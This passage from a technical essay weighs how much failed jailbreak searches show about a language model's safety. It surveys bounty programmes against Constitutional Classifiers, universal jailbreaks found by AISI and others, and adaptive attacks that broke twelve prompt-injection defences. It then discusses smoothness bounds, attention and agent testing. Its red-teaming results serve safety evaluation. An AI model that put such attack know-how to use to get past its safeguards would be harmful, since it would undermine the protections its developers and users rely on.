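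The clustering affects how strong the two clean results are as evidence. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on their share, which still allows about 300,000 among 100 million. Finding none among the expert's 500 puts a bound of 0.6% on the share of such expert choices that work. But if the expert's choices are at least 12 times as likely to work as random ones, as they were on Grok and Gemini, the positive controls here, the bound on random combinations falls to 0.05%. However, the better-defended models may have been trained against exactly the techniques that experienced red-teamers favour, in which case the expert would have no such advantage on them.

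The grading was also biased towards clean results. In a check of 600 attempts, the automated judges missed 23.6% of the attacks that people identified as successful. If they missed the same share across all attempts, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, too low to count as universal.

### Constitutional Classifiers under longer search

The best-documented clean results come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty programme for an early version. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.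 About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

The result depended heavily on the definition of success. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives. Willison, a software developer, wrote on his blog that he was disappointed by the goal of a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that an amateur would need help with nearly every step of making a weapon, and that many high-scoring answers exploited the grading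 and were less useful than they looked.

One report seemed at first to answer everything, because an error in the test setup had let a little text through after the classifier flagged it. The researchers didn't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is a fair way to judge the method, but anyone using that system would have received the answers. The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could hardly have released the system that produced the clean result.

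For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a version of its classifier-guarded system that made far fewer unnecessary refusals. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. In the last two, four participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged one participant's jailbreak universal and another's borderline universal.

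The public trial used different questions and classifiers, so it does not necessarily overturn the first clean result. Participants also had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack. Even if both systems were equally strong, the results could have differed by chance. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, a programme of 4,720 hours would find none 28% of the time. The public trial therefore contradicts the conclusion that no universal jailbreak existed, but is compatible with the conclusion that finding one takes thousands of hours of collective effort.

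Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested four later systems in similar bounty programmes, each with eight questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The last column shows how many got answers to all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
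|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original design, reimplemented | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The third system is the clearest case of a clean result that failed. Its bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result still shows that the system was hard for the programme's participants to break, but it is weaker evidence about people with more skill and better equipment.

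Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust of the four systems. The counts are too small to support much of a ranking. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 1.1 universal jailbreaks, with a 32% chance of none. The single high-risk jailbreak is slightly better evidence of improvement over the original, whose rate would produce between three and four on average, and one or none only about 12% of the time. The third system's rate would produce between one and two, so there is no clear sign of improvement over that system.

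### Twelve defences and a stronger attacker

Clean results on published defences have fared much worse. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attackers learned from each attempt, chose methods to suit the defence, and had plenty of computing power. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. MetaSecAlign had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard collection, but let through 96% of these adaptive attacks. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors in the group, let through 71%.

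Many of the original evaluations reused attacks that had worked on earlier models, and some of the defences were trained on such attacks. Their clean results showed that a defence could stop the attacks its designers had in mind. A few defences were also tested against automated searches, but Nasr and colleagues criticise these searches as generic, run on small budgets and not adapted to the defence.

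They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of scenarios, their automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A team relying on the automated search alone would have wrongly reported a clean result for the other 31%. This compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the program.

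The twelve defences aren't a random sample of clean results, because Nasr and colleagues picked them to cover a range of techniques. The researchers wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so some of the defences may still stop attackers with little time. But they reported results for all twelve, so the high attack success rates don't come from publishing only the successful attacks.

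OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows a milder version of the same gap. It reports separate scores for resisting known prompt injections and for resisting stronger attacks in largely the same format. GPT-5.4 scored 99.8% on the known attacks and 69.7% on the stronger ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% and 91%. Once a model resists every attack in a fixed set, the set can no longer measure how much the model has left to improve.

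### The models that held in July 2026

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI warns that a model without a universal jailbreak "is not certified secure". It puts the cost of finding one at $58 for Grok 4.5 and at more than $14,000, if one exists at all, for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The second figure reflects how much searching FAR.AI did, and it applies to an attacker who draws combinations at random from the same toolkit. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks, which they consider particularly effective against the best-defended models.

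Adaptive attackers had already broken some of the models that later had clean results. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. But experts at AISI had earlier found one that got prohibited answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today reports that finding it took about six hours. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards before FAR.AI ran its tests, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

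GPT-5.6 has a similar record. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Penligent, a security company, writes that according to the system card, AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. FAR.AI's clean result came days after the launch. The repairs to KataGo followed a similar pattern, in which the defended program beat every attacker it had already faced but lost to a new one.

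Claude Fable 5 has a better but disputed record. HEAL Security reports that an external bounty programme before launch ran for more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. Within days of the release in June, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing, and in one case to demonstrate how to exploit one. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because much weaker models could do the same things. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests, and said on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak.

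Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The same kind of check had found 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. The drop suggests progress against known attacks, but those are the easiest for a developer to train against, and the suspension cut the testing of Fable 5 short. Anthropic rejected another public claim of a break. According to SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere.

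By mid-July, people had reported narrow or minor breaks of Fable 5, but none that Anthropic accepted as universal. Both developers soon released newer models, and much of the later testing has gone to those. The lack of a widely accepted universal break in the July models since then is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be if testers had kept attacking them.

### Failure rates at the end of 2026

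Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, measures how often a single attempt breaks a model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists results for 24 models from a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026. The success rate ranged from 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 230 attempts on the first model and six on the second. In Gray Swan's separate tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, 2.3% and 3.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests count any break, which is much easier to achieve than a universal jailbreak.

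A single tester's clean result can be very weak evidence that a model is safe. In one large contest, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 participants achieved any break, so nearly three-quarters had a clean result on models that others broke thousands of times. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance of success, a participant who made about 11 attempts would have a three-quarters chance of finding nothing, but the average participant made more than 1,200. Either a few participants made most of the attempts or a few were much better at breaking the models, and probably both were true.

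Bad behaviour in ordinary use is much rarer. OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 itself, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rarer kinds of behaviour. The universal jailbreaks that AISI found before launch don't contradict this forecast, since hardly any ordinary user would send one. Most of the results that later searches overturned were claims that a system was hard to break.

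### Which results become public

A list of overturned clean results can make clean results seem to fail more often than they do. Bounty programmes pay people for breaks, and a working jailbreak makes news, while someone who spends a month failing to break a model has little to publish. Suppose later searches overturn 20 out of 100 clean results, and the public hears about 90% of those but only 10% of the ones that held. People would then know of 18 that failed and 8 that held, and might conclude that about 70% of clean results fail when the true figure is 20%.

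Other biases make clean results look more reliable than they are. Criminals and intelligence agencies have good reason to keep a working jailbreak to themselves, and a developer can repair a weakness without announcing it. Many clean results have probably gone unchallenged because nobody looked again. Developers also choose which of their own tests to describe at a launch, when they have good reason to mention a long search that found nothing.

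Testers who publish their results whatever the outcome provide better evidence. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a 2025 FAR.AI newsletter, reported critical weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A year later, FAR.AI reported that newer models from the same two companies had withstood its attacks, while two competitors' models had not. Because FAR.AI had publicised the earlier weaknesses, it had no obvious reason to go easy on the newer models. Its reports still can't establish what proportion of clean results hold up. Measuring that would require listing a set of clean results in advance, attacking every system on the list with the same effort, and publishing all the outcomes.

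## How architecture changes what a clean test shows

Nearly all the language models in these contests and bounty programmes share one basic design. A clean result on a different kind of system may justify much stronger or much weaker conclusions, because the way a system turns inputs into outputs determines whether a pass on one input is evidence about nearby inputs.

### From lookup tables to linear models

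A lookup table stores a separate answer for every input. Each answer can be set independently of the others, so passing a test on one input is no evidence about neighbouring inputs. Testers can still bound the share of bad answers by checking a random sample of entries.

Conventional programs are only somewhat better in this respect. Littlewood and Strigini write that digital systems generally implement discontinuous mappings from inputs to outputs, and conclude that engineers can't assume continuity when they validate software. Programs fail on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, and seldom because an identifiable stress became too great.

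Safety margins don't carry over to software from other kinds of engineering. If a bridge holds 60 tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold 40, because the strain rises with the load. That inference depends on an identifiable stress and a response that changes continuously with it. But a program that divides by the number of users minus 40 will work with 60 users and crash with exactly 40. Heavy load does affect some software, such as operating systems, but Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody clearly understands how. They consider stress testing more useful for finding bugs than for measuring dependability.

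Bishop's reactor programs, whose failures filled solid regions, are consistent with this. A program can behave smoothly over a long stretch of inputs and change abruptly at the end of it. A passed test is some evidence about other inputs that follow the same path through the code, but a tester who sees only inputs and outputs doesn't know which inputs those are.

In a decision tree, a tester can find out exactly where it stops. The tree asks a series of questions such as "is the income above 30,000?", each about one input variable, and gives a fixed answer at the end of each series. The questions divide the input space into boxes, and every input in a box gets the same output. With the list of boxes, a tester can see everything the tree will ever do by running one test in each. (The right answer may still vary within a box. If a tree approves every loan in a box, it may be wrong about some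 of the applicants.)

Without that list, the inference depends on the size of the boxes. A tree could divide the 100-by-100 grid from the earlier example into four large boxes, or into 10,000 single cells, which would make it a lookup table. A random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, can have a huge number of small boxes. If 100 trees each have 100 splits, spread evenly over ten input variables, each variable has about 1,000 thresholds. The vote is constant within each combination of intervals between thresholds, but there are up to 10³⁰ combinations.

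If a tester can see the weighted total that a linear model calculates, they can work out every weight and the constant term with one more test than there are variables, provided that no test is redundant. For a model with 10,000 variables, 10,001 tests are enough to calculate its output for any other input. If the tester sees only a pass or a fail, the inference is weaker but still useful, because any input on a straight line between two passing inputs must also pass.

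A tester who knows the weights can calculate how far a passing input is from the nearest failure. The distance is the margin (how far the total is from the threshold) divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. In the earlier example of a 10,000-pixel image with weights of +1 or −1, the total was 20 and the divisor is 100, so the nearest failure is 0.2 away. Every image less than 0.2 away also passes, but that distance is very small, and an attacker can cover it by changing every pixel by just 0.002.

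### Confidence that fades with distance

Unlike linear models, radial-basis networks are confident only near typical examples of a class. Each unit stores one such example as its centre, and its output falls as the input moves away. In the simplest version, the confidence at distance *r* is exp(−β*r*²), where β sets how fast it falls. The confidence exceeds one half only within a distance of about 0.83/√β. Inputs farther away get an uncertain answer, including those that nobody imagined.

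*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* compares a radial-basis network with other kinds on handwritten digits, using the one-step attack that changes each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. A shallow linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. The radial-basis network got 55.4% wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

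A developer could therefore have the network decline to answer when its confidence is low. Its confidence in its mistakes averaged 1.2%, so at most 12% of them can have had a confidence of 10% or more. If the network declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 10%, it would give a wrong answer to at most about 7% of the altered digits. That figure applies only to this attack, which uses a linear approximation of the network and isn't designed to raise its confidence. A better attack would move the image towards the centre of another class. To produce a confident mistake, though, the attacker would have to get the image within a known distance of that centre, so a tester knows where to look for such mistakes.

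But these networks don't generalise well. A digit shifted a few pixels to the left looks the same to a person but is far from the original when measured pixel by pixel. The researchers also tried to train deep versions, but every model that resisted the attack made many errors on its own training data. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) later reported more success with networks that had radial-basis units in the last layer and could reject inputs. These resisted several attacks, and relatively few adversarial examples transferred between them and ordinary image classifiers.

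### Multiplying the layers of a deep network

To extend a passed test to nearby inputs, researchers usually bound an ordinary deep network's Lipschitz constant. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they multiply the limits on how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this product arguably the most popular bound for large networks because it is easy to compute, but warns that it can be much too conservative.

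Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, explain why. A layer stretches some directions more than others. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. In practice, these directions tend to be misaligned. If they were random, and each layer stretched one direction far more than the rest, every join between layers would reduce the true constant by a factor of about π. Five layers have four joins, so the product would be about 100 times too large.

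They measured the gap on networks with only two input numbers, few enough to search for the steepest slope on a grid. For a network with ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the steepest slope they found was about 17. Suppose the output is a harm score 10 points below the danger line. One pass then covers every input within a distance of 0.58 if the constant is 17, but only 0.0005 if it is 19,248. A tester relying on the product would need more than a million times as many tests to cover the whole space, even with just two input numbers.

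Scaman and Virmaux's improved method lowered the bound to 2,463, still far above 17. On AlexNet, the product was 36 million and the improved method gave about 5 million, though the weights differed from those Szegedy and colleagues used. Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, so there is probably no efficient method that computes it exactly for every network.

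*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that sampled slopes give only a lower limit on the constant, so the steepest one found can't replace the bounds. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe a method that applies extreme value theory to sampled slopes, much as Jones and colleagues applied it to near-misses. The method gives tighter estimates but no formal guarantee. Exact methods can compute the slope around a single input, but only for small networks.

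### A preference for simple functions

None of these bounds explains why deep networks usually do work on inputs they haven't seen. A large network has enough weights to imitate a lookup table, so a pass on one input could in principle be as uninformative about other inputs as it is for a table. Many researchers think training favours simple functions and so rarely produces a network that behaves this way. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* and *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) both argue for a bias towards simplicity. Other work has looked for the same bias in transformers, the design behind most language models.

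This matters a lot for testing. Suppose a system takes seven yes-or-no values as input, so there are 128 possible inputs, and it passes on 100 of them. If every pattern of passes and failures were equally likely beforehand, each of the other 28 inputs would still fail with probability one half, and the chance that all 28 pass would be about one in 268 million.

Now suppose that training favours simple patterns, so that each extra bit needed to describe a pattern halves its probability. Compared with "never fails", the pattern "never fails, except on input 93" needs seven more bits to name the input and, say, three more to state that there is an exception, so it is 1,024 times less likely. With 28 untested inputs, all the single-exception patterns together are 28/1,024, or about 2.7%, as likely as "never fails". The same 100 passes are now strong evidence that there are no failures.

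This reassurance mostly disappears in a large input space. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, naming one input takes 40 bits, but there are also 2⁴⁰ inputs to name. These two effects cancel, so before any testing a single exception somewhere is one eighth as likely as no exception at all. A million clean tests rule out about one in a million of the possible exceptions and leave that figure almost unchanged. A preference for simplicity makes every particular exception unlikely, and a large scatter of unrelated exceptions extremely unlikely, but it leaves a fair chance that there is one exception somewhere. (The rule of halving for each bit is only an illustration, and real training may be more or less strict.)

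Simple functions can be unsafe. "Give bad advice in Tagalog" is a short rule that affects millions of people. Simple functions can also have scattered failures. The faulty program that failed whenever both of its inputs were divisible by 4 had a very short description, but its failures were isolated points. So a preference for simplicity supports the premise that failures have something in common, but testers still have to guess what that is.

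### Transformers and agents

A transformer's attention layers make the Lipschitz problem worse. Attention replaces each token's list of numbers with a weighted average over all the tokens, giving more weight to those whose lists match its own, as measured by a dot product (multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results). Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the numbers can be arbitrarily large.

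An example with three tokens, each a single number (0, *s* and −*s*), shows why. The first token matches all three equally well, so its new value is their plain average, which is 0. If the first token moves slightly above 0, it matches *s* better and −*s* worse, and the average shifts towards *s*. In the simplest case, the rate of change is (1 + 2*s*²)/3, which is 1 when *s* is 1, 67 when *s* is 10, and 6,667 when *s* is 100. The rate grows without limit as the other two tokens move further apart.

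Kim and colleagues proposed a version of attention that compares tokens by distance instead of by dot product and has a finite constant for any given input length. They also noted that ordinary attention has one if its inputs are bounded. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) point out that most transformers already bound these inputs by rescaling each token before or after every attention layer. They proved that the constant for one attention layer then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. On real text in two older models, BERT and GPT-2, it grew more slowly, as the fourth root. If a prompt grows from 100 tokens to 10,000, the sensitivity rises by a factor of about 3 at the rate seen on real text and by a factor of 10 at the worst-case rate, which they reached with inputs built for the purpose. A clean result on short prompts is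 therefore weaker evidence about long ones, particularly if an attacker writes them.

Developers can force a whole transformer to be smooth, but so far this has made it much less accurate. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept every weight matrix within a limit throughout training in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Their 145-million-parameter model with a Lipschitz constant below 10 had an accuracy of 21% on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound on the constant rise to 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, a 10-point lead in the model's scores would guarantee that its top answer stays the same only for input changes smaller than about 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to be useful.

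The actual model is probably far less sensitive than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. As with the ten-layer network, the bound describes a worst case that may never occur, but no one knows how to rule it out. Luo and colleagues still describe constraining the Lipschitz constant of transformers as an open problem.

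These constants also measure changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens, while users and attackers change words. For text, Luo and colleagues suggest edit distance, which counts the character replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one string into another. Rocamora and colleagues trained a simpler text classifier whose scores can change only by a limited amount per edit. If each edit can reduce the top label's lead by at most 1, a label with a lead of 3.5 stays on top after any three edits. That would protect against typing errors but not against a rewrite of the whole request.

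An agent with memory and tools is harder still to test, because its input is everything that has happened so far. The same instruction may follow a failed login, an email from a stranger or a note the agent wrote to itself last week. If each of 50 steps can turn out in three ways, there are about 7 × 10²³ possible histories, and a test run follows one of them. A small difference between two runs, such as whether a file exists, may also decide which tool the agent uses next, and from then on the runs have little in common. Failures then depend on particular combinations of events, as Littlewood and Strigini described for conventional software.

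If an agent remembers earlier tests, later ones aren't independent, and a hundred clean runs may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent runs. Erasing the memory after each task restores independence and greatly shortens the histories that can affect the agent's behavior. This makes the agent less useful but a clean result more informative.

| System | What a tester can infer from one pass | What the inference requires |
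|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Nothing about other inputs | |
| Conventional program | Probably a pass on inputs that follow the same path through the code | The code's branches |
| Decision tree | The same output throughout one box | The tree's thresholds |
| Linear model | A pass within an exact distance | The score and the weights |
| Radial-basis network | Little about accuracy, but confident answers occur only near the centres | The centres and widths |
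| Deep network | A pass within a guaranteed distance, usually tiny | The score and a bound on the Lipschitz constant |
| Transformer | As for a deep network, with a distance that tends to shrink as the input gets longer | Also a limit on the size of the token representations |
| Agent with memory and tools | Very little about other histories | A way to restore the same starting state |

### Making a system smooth on purpose

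A developer who can't show that a system is smooth can build a smooth one around it. One way is randomised smoothing, which Goldwasser and colleagues analysed as a defence against backdoors. The smoothed classifier returns the answer that the original gives most often on noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for it when the noise in each pixel is normal with standard deviation σ.

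Suppose there are two labels, and the original classifier answers "cat" on a share *p* of the noisy copies of an image, where *p* is more than one half. An attacker now shifts the image by a distance *d*. The argument finds the worst classifier that is consistent with *p*:

1. The shift moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Some images become more likely to occur in the cloud and others less likely.
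2. How much an image's probability changes depends only on its position along the direction of the shift. Images at the back of the cloud lose the most.
3. In the worst case, all the "cat" answers are therefore at the back, and a flat boundary separates them from the rest.
4. Since a share *p* of the original cloud lies behind this boundary, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(*p*) in front of the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.
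5. After the shift, the boundary is only σΦ⁻¹(*p*) − *d* in front of the image, so a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/σ) of the copies still gets the answer "cat".
6. This share stays above one half as long as *d* < σΦ⁻¹(*p*).

So the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within a distance of σΦ⁻¹(*p*). Ford and colleagues used the same formula, with *p* as the share of copies that pass, to predict an ordinary network's distance to the nearest failure. That prediction can be wrong, but for the smoothed classifier the distance is guaranteed, and Cohen and colleagues stress that the guarantee assumes nothing about the original network.

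Nobody can calculate *p* exactly, so the developer has to estimate it by sampling. If all *n* copies get the same answer, the lowest value of *p* compatible with this at 99.9% confidence solves *p*ⁿ = 0.001. With *n* = 100,000, that value is 0.99993 and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 3.8, so the guaranteed distance is about 3.8σ. It would be about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 4.3σ with a million. A sampling bound normally applies only to random inputs, but this one covers every input within the guaranteed distance, including any that an attacker might choose.

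The method reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. Cohen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels. A distance of 1 allows one colour value in one pixel to change from its minimum to its maximum, or 1,000 such values to change by 8 steps out of 255 each.

| Guaranteed distance | Photographs with a correct, guaranteed label | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
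|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

More noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, though at a low noise level the classifier then declined to answer 12% of the time.

The guarantee is also only that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the size of the ball in which the wrong label is guaranteed. A smoothed classifier therefore satisfies the premise that failures fill regions, at least when the wrong label wins by a clear majority. Testers would still have to place a test in every such region, which the experiment with spheres showed to be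 hopeless in hundreds of dimensions.

Since 2019, researchers have increased the guaranteed distances by combining smoothing with adversarial training. They have also developed noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, so that the guaranteed region can extend further where the classifier is less sensitive. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes both, along with a series of negative results about smoothing. Random noise is still a poor fit for prompts, and Luo and colleagues list large architectures such as transformers among the remaining challenges for certified guarantees in general.

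### Whether behavioural tests depend on architecture

One could conclude that architecture doesn't matter for behavioural testing, since the tester only looks at inputs and outputs. Cohen and colleagues give a practical reason to like methods that don't depend on architecture. Other ways of certifying a network either assume a particular design or need extensive changes for each new one, and it is unclear whether modern networks satisfy any convenient assumption. The sampling bound and the isoperimetric inequality have the same advantage, because they hold for a lookup table as well as for a transformer.

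The same clean result can support different conclusions for different architectures. Suppose a lookup table, a decision tree and a linear model each pass 1,000 random tests. The sampling bound on the failure rate is 0.3% for all three, and the tests support no stronger conclusion about the lookup table. If the decision tree has 50 equally likely boxes, and each box is entirely good or entirely bad, the chance that the tests missed at least one box is less than one in ten million, so the tree almost certainly has no failures. If the linear model has ten inputs and the testers recorded its scores, the first 11 tests were enough to locate every failure.

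For a given failure set, the chance that random tests find no failures depends only on how likely they are to land in that set, whatever the architecture. The architecture affects which failure sets were plausible before testing. In the toy grid, for example, the regular layout was more useful than random tests only to a tester who thought the failures might form a block.

Knowledge of the architecture can also help testers search. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, used the fact that random forests and many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they consist of flat pieces. Their method estimates how often normally distributed inputs will push the output over a threshold:

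1. An exact optimisation program finds the most probable failing input.
2. The tester draws a flat boundary through that input, sets aside everything beyond it and searches the remaining inputs for the next most probable failure.
3. The search continues until the program shows that no failures remain.
4. The tester draws samples around all the inputs found and weights each one to correct for the way it was chosen.

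If the search missed one of these inputs, a stray sample near it could get an enormous weight and ruin the estimate. The third step prevents this, but it works only because the optimisation program can use the model's equations. A tester who could see only inputs and outputs could never be sure that the list was complete.

The usefulness of gradients also depends on the architecture. In a decision tree, a tiny change to an input almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives an attack no direction to follow. The attack's failure is therefore no evidence that the tree is safe. The same failure on an ordinary image classifier would be much stronger evidence, because such attacks usually succeed there. Whether testers can observe near-misses depends on the architecture too. A language model that samples its answers can produce them, but a program that always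 gives the same answer to a given input only passes or fails, unless testers can find an internal score.

There is also evidence that architecture matters less than one might think, at least among neural networks trained in similar ways. The boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured depended more on training than on architecture, and Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer shared KataGo's weakness. A tester can therefore expect some findings from one such network to apply to another. The low transfer between radial-basis networks and ordinary classifiers suggests that fewer findings will apply when the architectures differ more.

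### Measuring an unfamiliar architecture

Someone testing a new kind of system can still use the sampling bounds but has to check nearly everything else, starting with whether the system has hidden memory. The tester can run the same input after different histories, and again after a full reset, and compare how much the answers vary. If the history matters, each test has to consist of a whole history, and the tester has to count independent runs on that basis.

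Next, the tester needs a measure of distance between inputs that fits the system. Candidates include edit distance, similarity of meaning and the number of shared features, and the tester can try each one with the local check used to find clusters among prompts. If 40% of failing inputs still fail after a slight change, but only 1% of passing inputs fail after one, failures cluster under that measure and a spread-out search makes sense. If both figures are 1%, a pass on one input is no evidence about its neighbours under that measure, however similar they look to a person. Whether failures cluster may differ from one kind of failure to another, as it did for Ammann and Knight's faults.

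If the system computes with numbers, the tester can compare the steepest slope found by sampling with an upper bound calculated from the system's parts. The true maximum slope lies between them. If the gap is small, each test result is guaranteed to hold within a useful distance of the tested input. If the gap is as large as the one between 17 and 19,248, the tester has observed smoothness only in the samples and can't rely on it against an attacker.

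A tester needs positive controls, such as deliberately planted failures, to find out whether a failed attack is informative. Suppose a gradient search finds 18 of 20 planted failures and a random search with the same budget finds 2. A clean gradient search is then much stronger evidence of safety than a clean random search, at least for failures like the planted ones. If both find 2, the gradients don't help, and even a long unsuccessful gradient search is weak evidence of safety. The tester can also use planted failures to study how training generalises, by teaching a small version of the system to misbehave on a few narrowly chosen inputs and measuring how far the misbehaviour spreads to others.

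Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts from near-misses for Claude models against a larger sample. Forecasts for a system that produces its answers differently need the same check, because the straight line used to make them may not fit that system.

Most of these measurements require observed failures, and a system with a clean record has none. The tester has to use earlier versions, smaller copies or deliberately flawed ones, and then argue that the real system is similar. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could make this argument rigorous for software, because there was no convincing measure of how similar two products are. Even if the systems are assumed to be similar, a short record supports only modest confidence. They calculated that someone with no prior opinion who sees a method succeed in all of *n* independent trials should expect the next trial to succeed with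 probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, if failures clustered in each of the first five systems built on a new architecture, the probability that they will also cluster in the sixth is 6/7, or about 86%.
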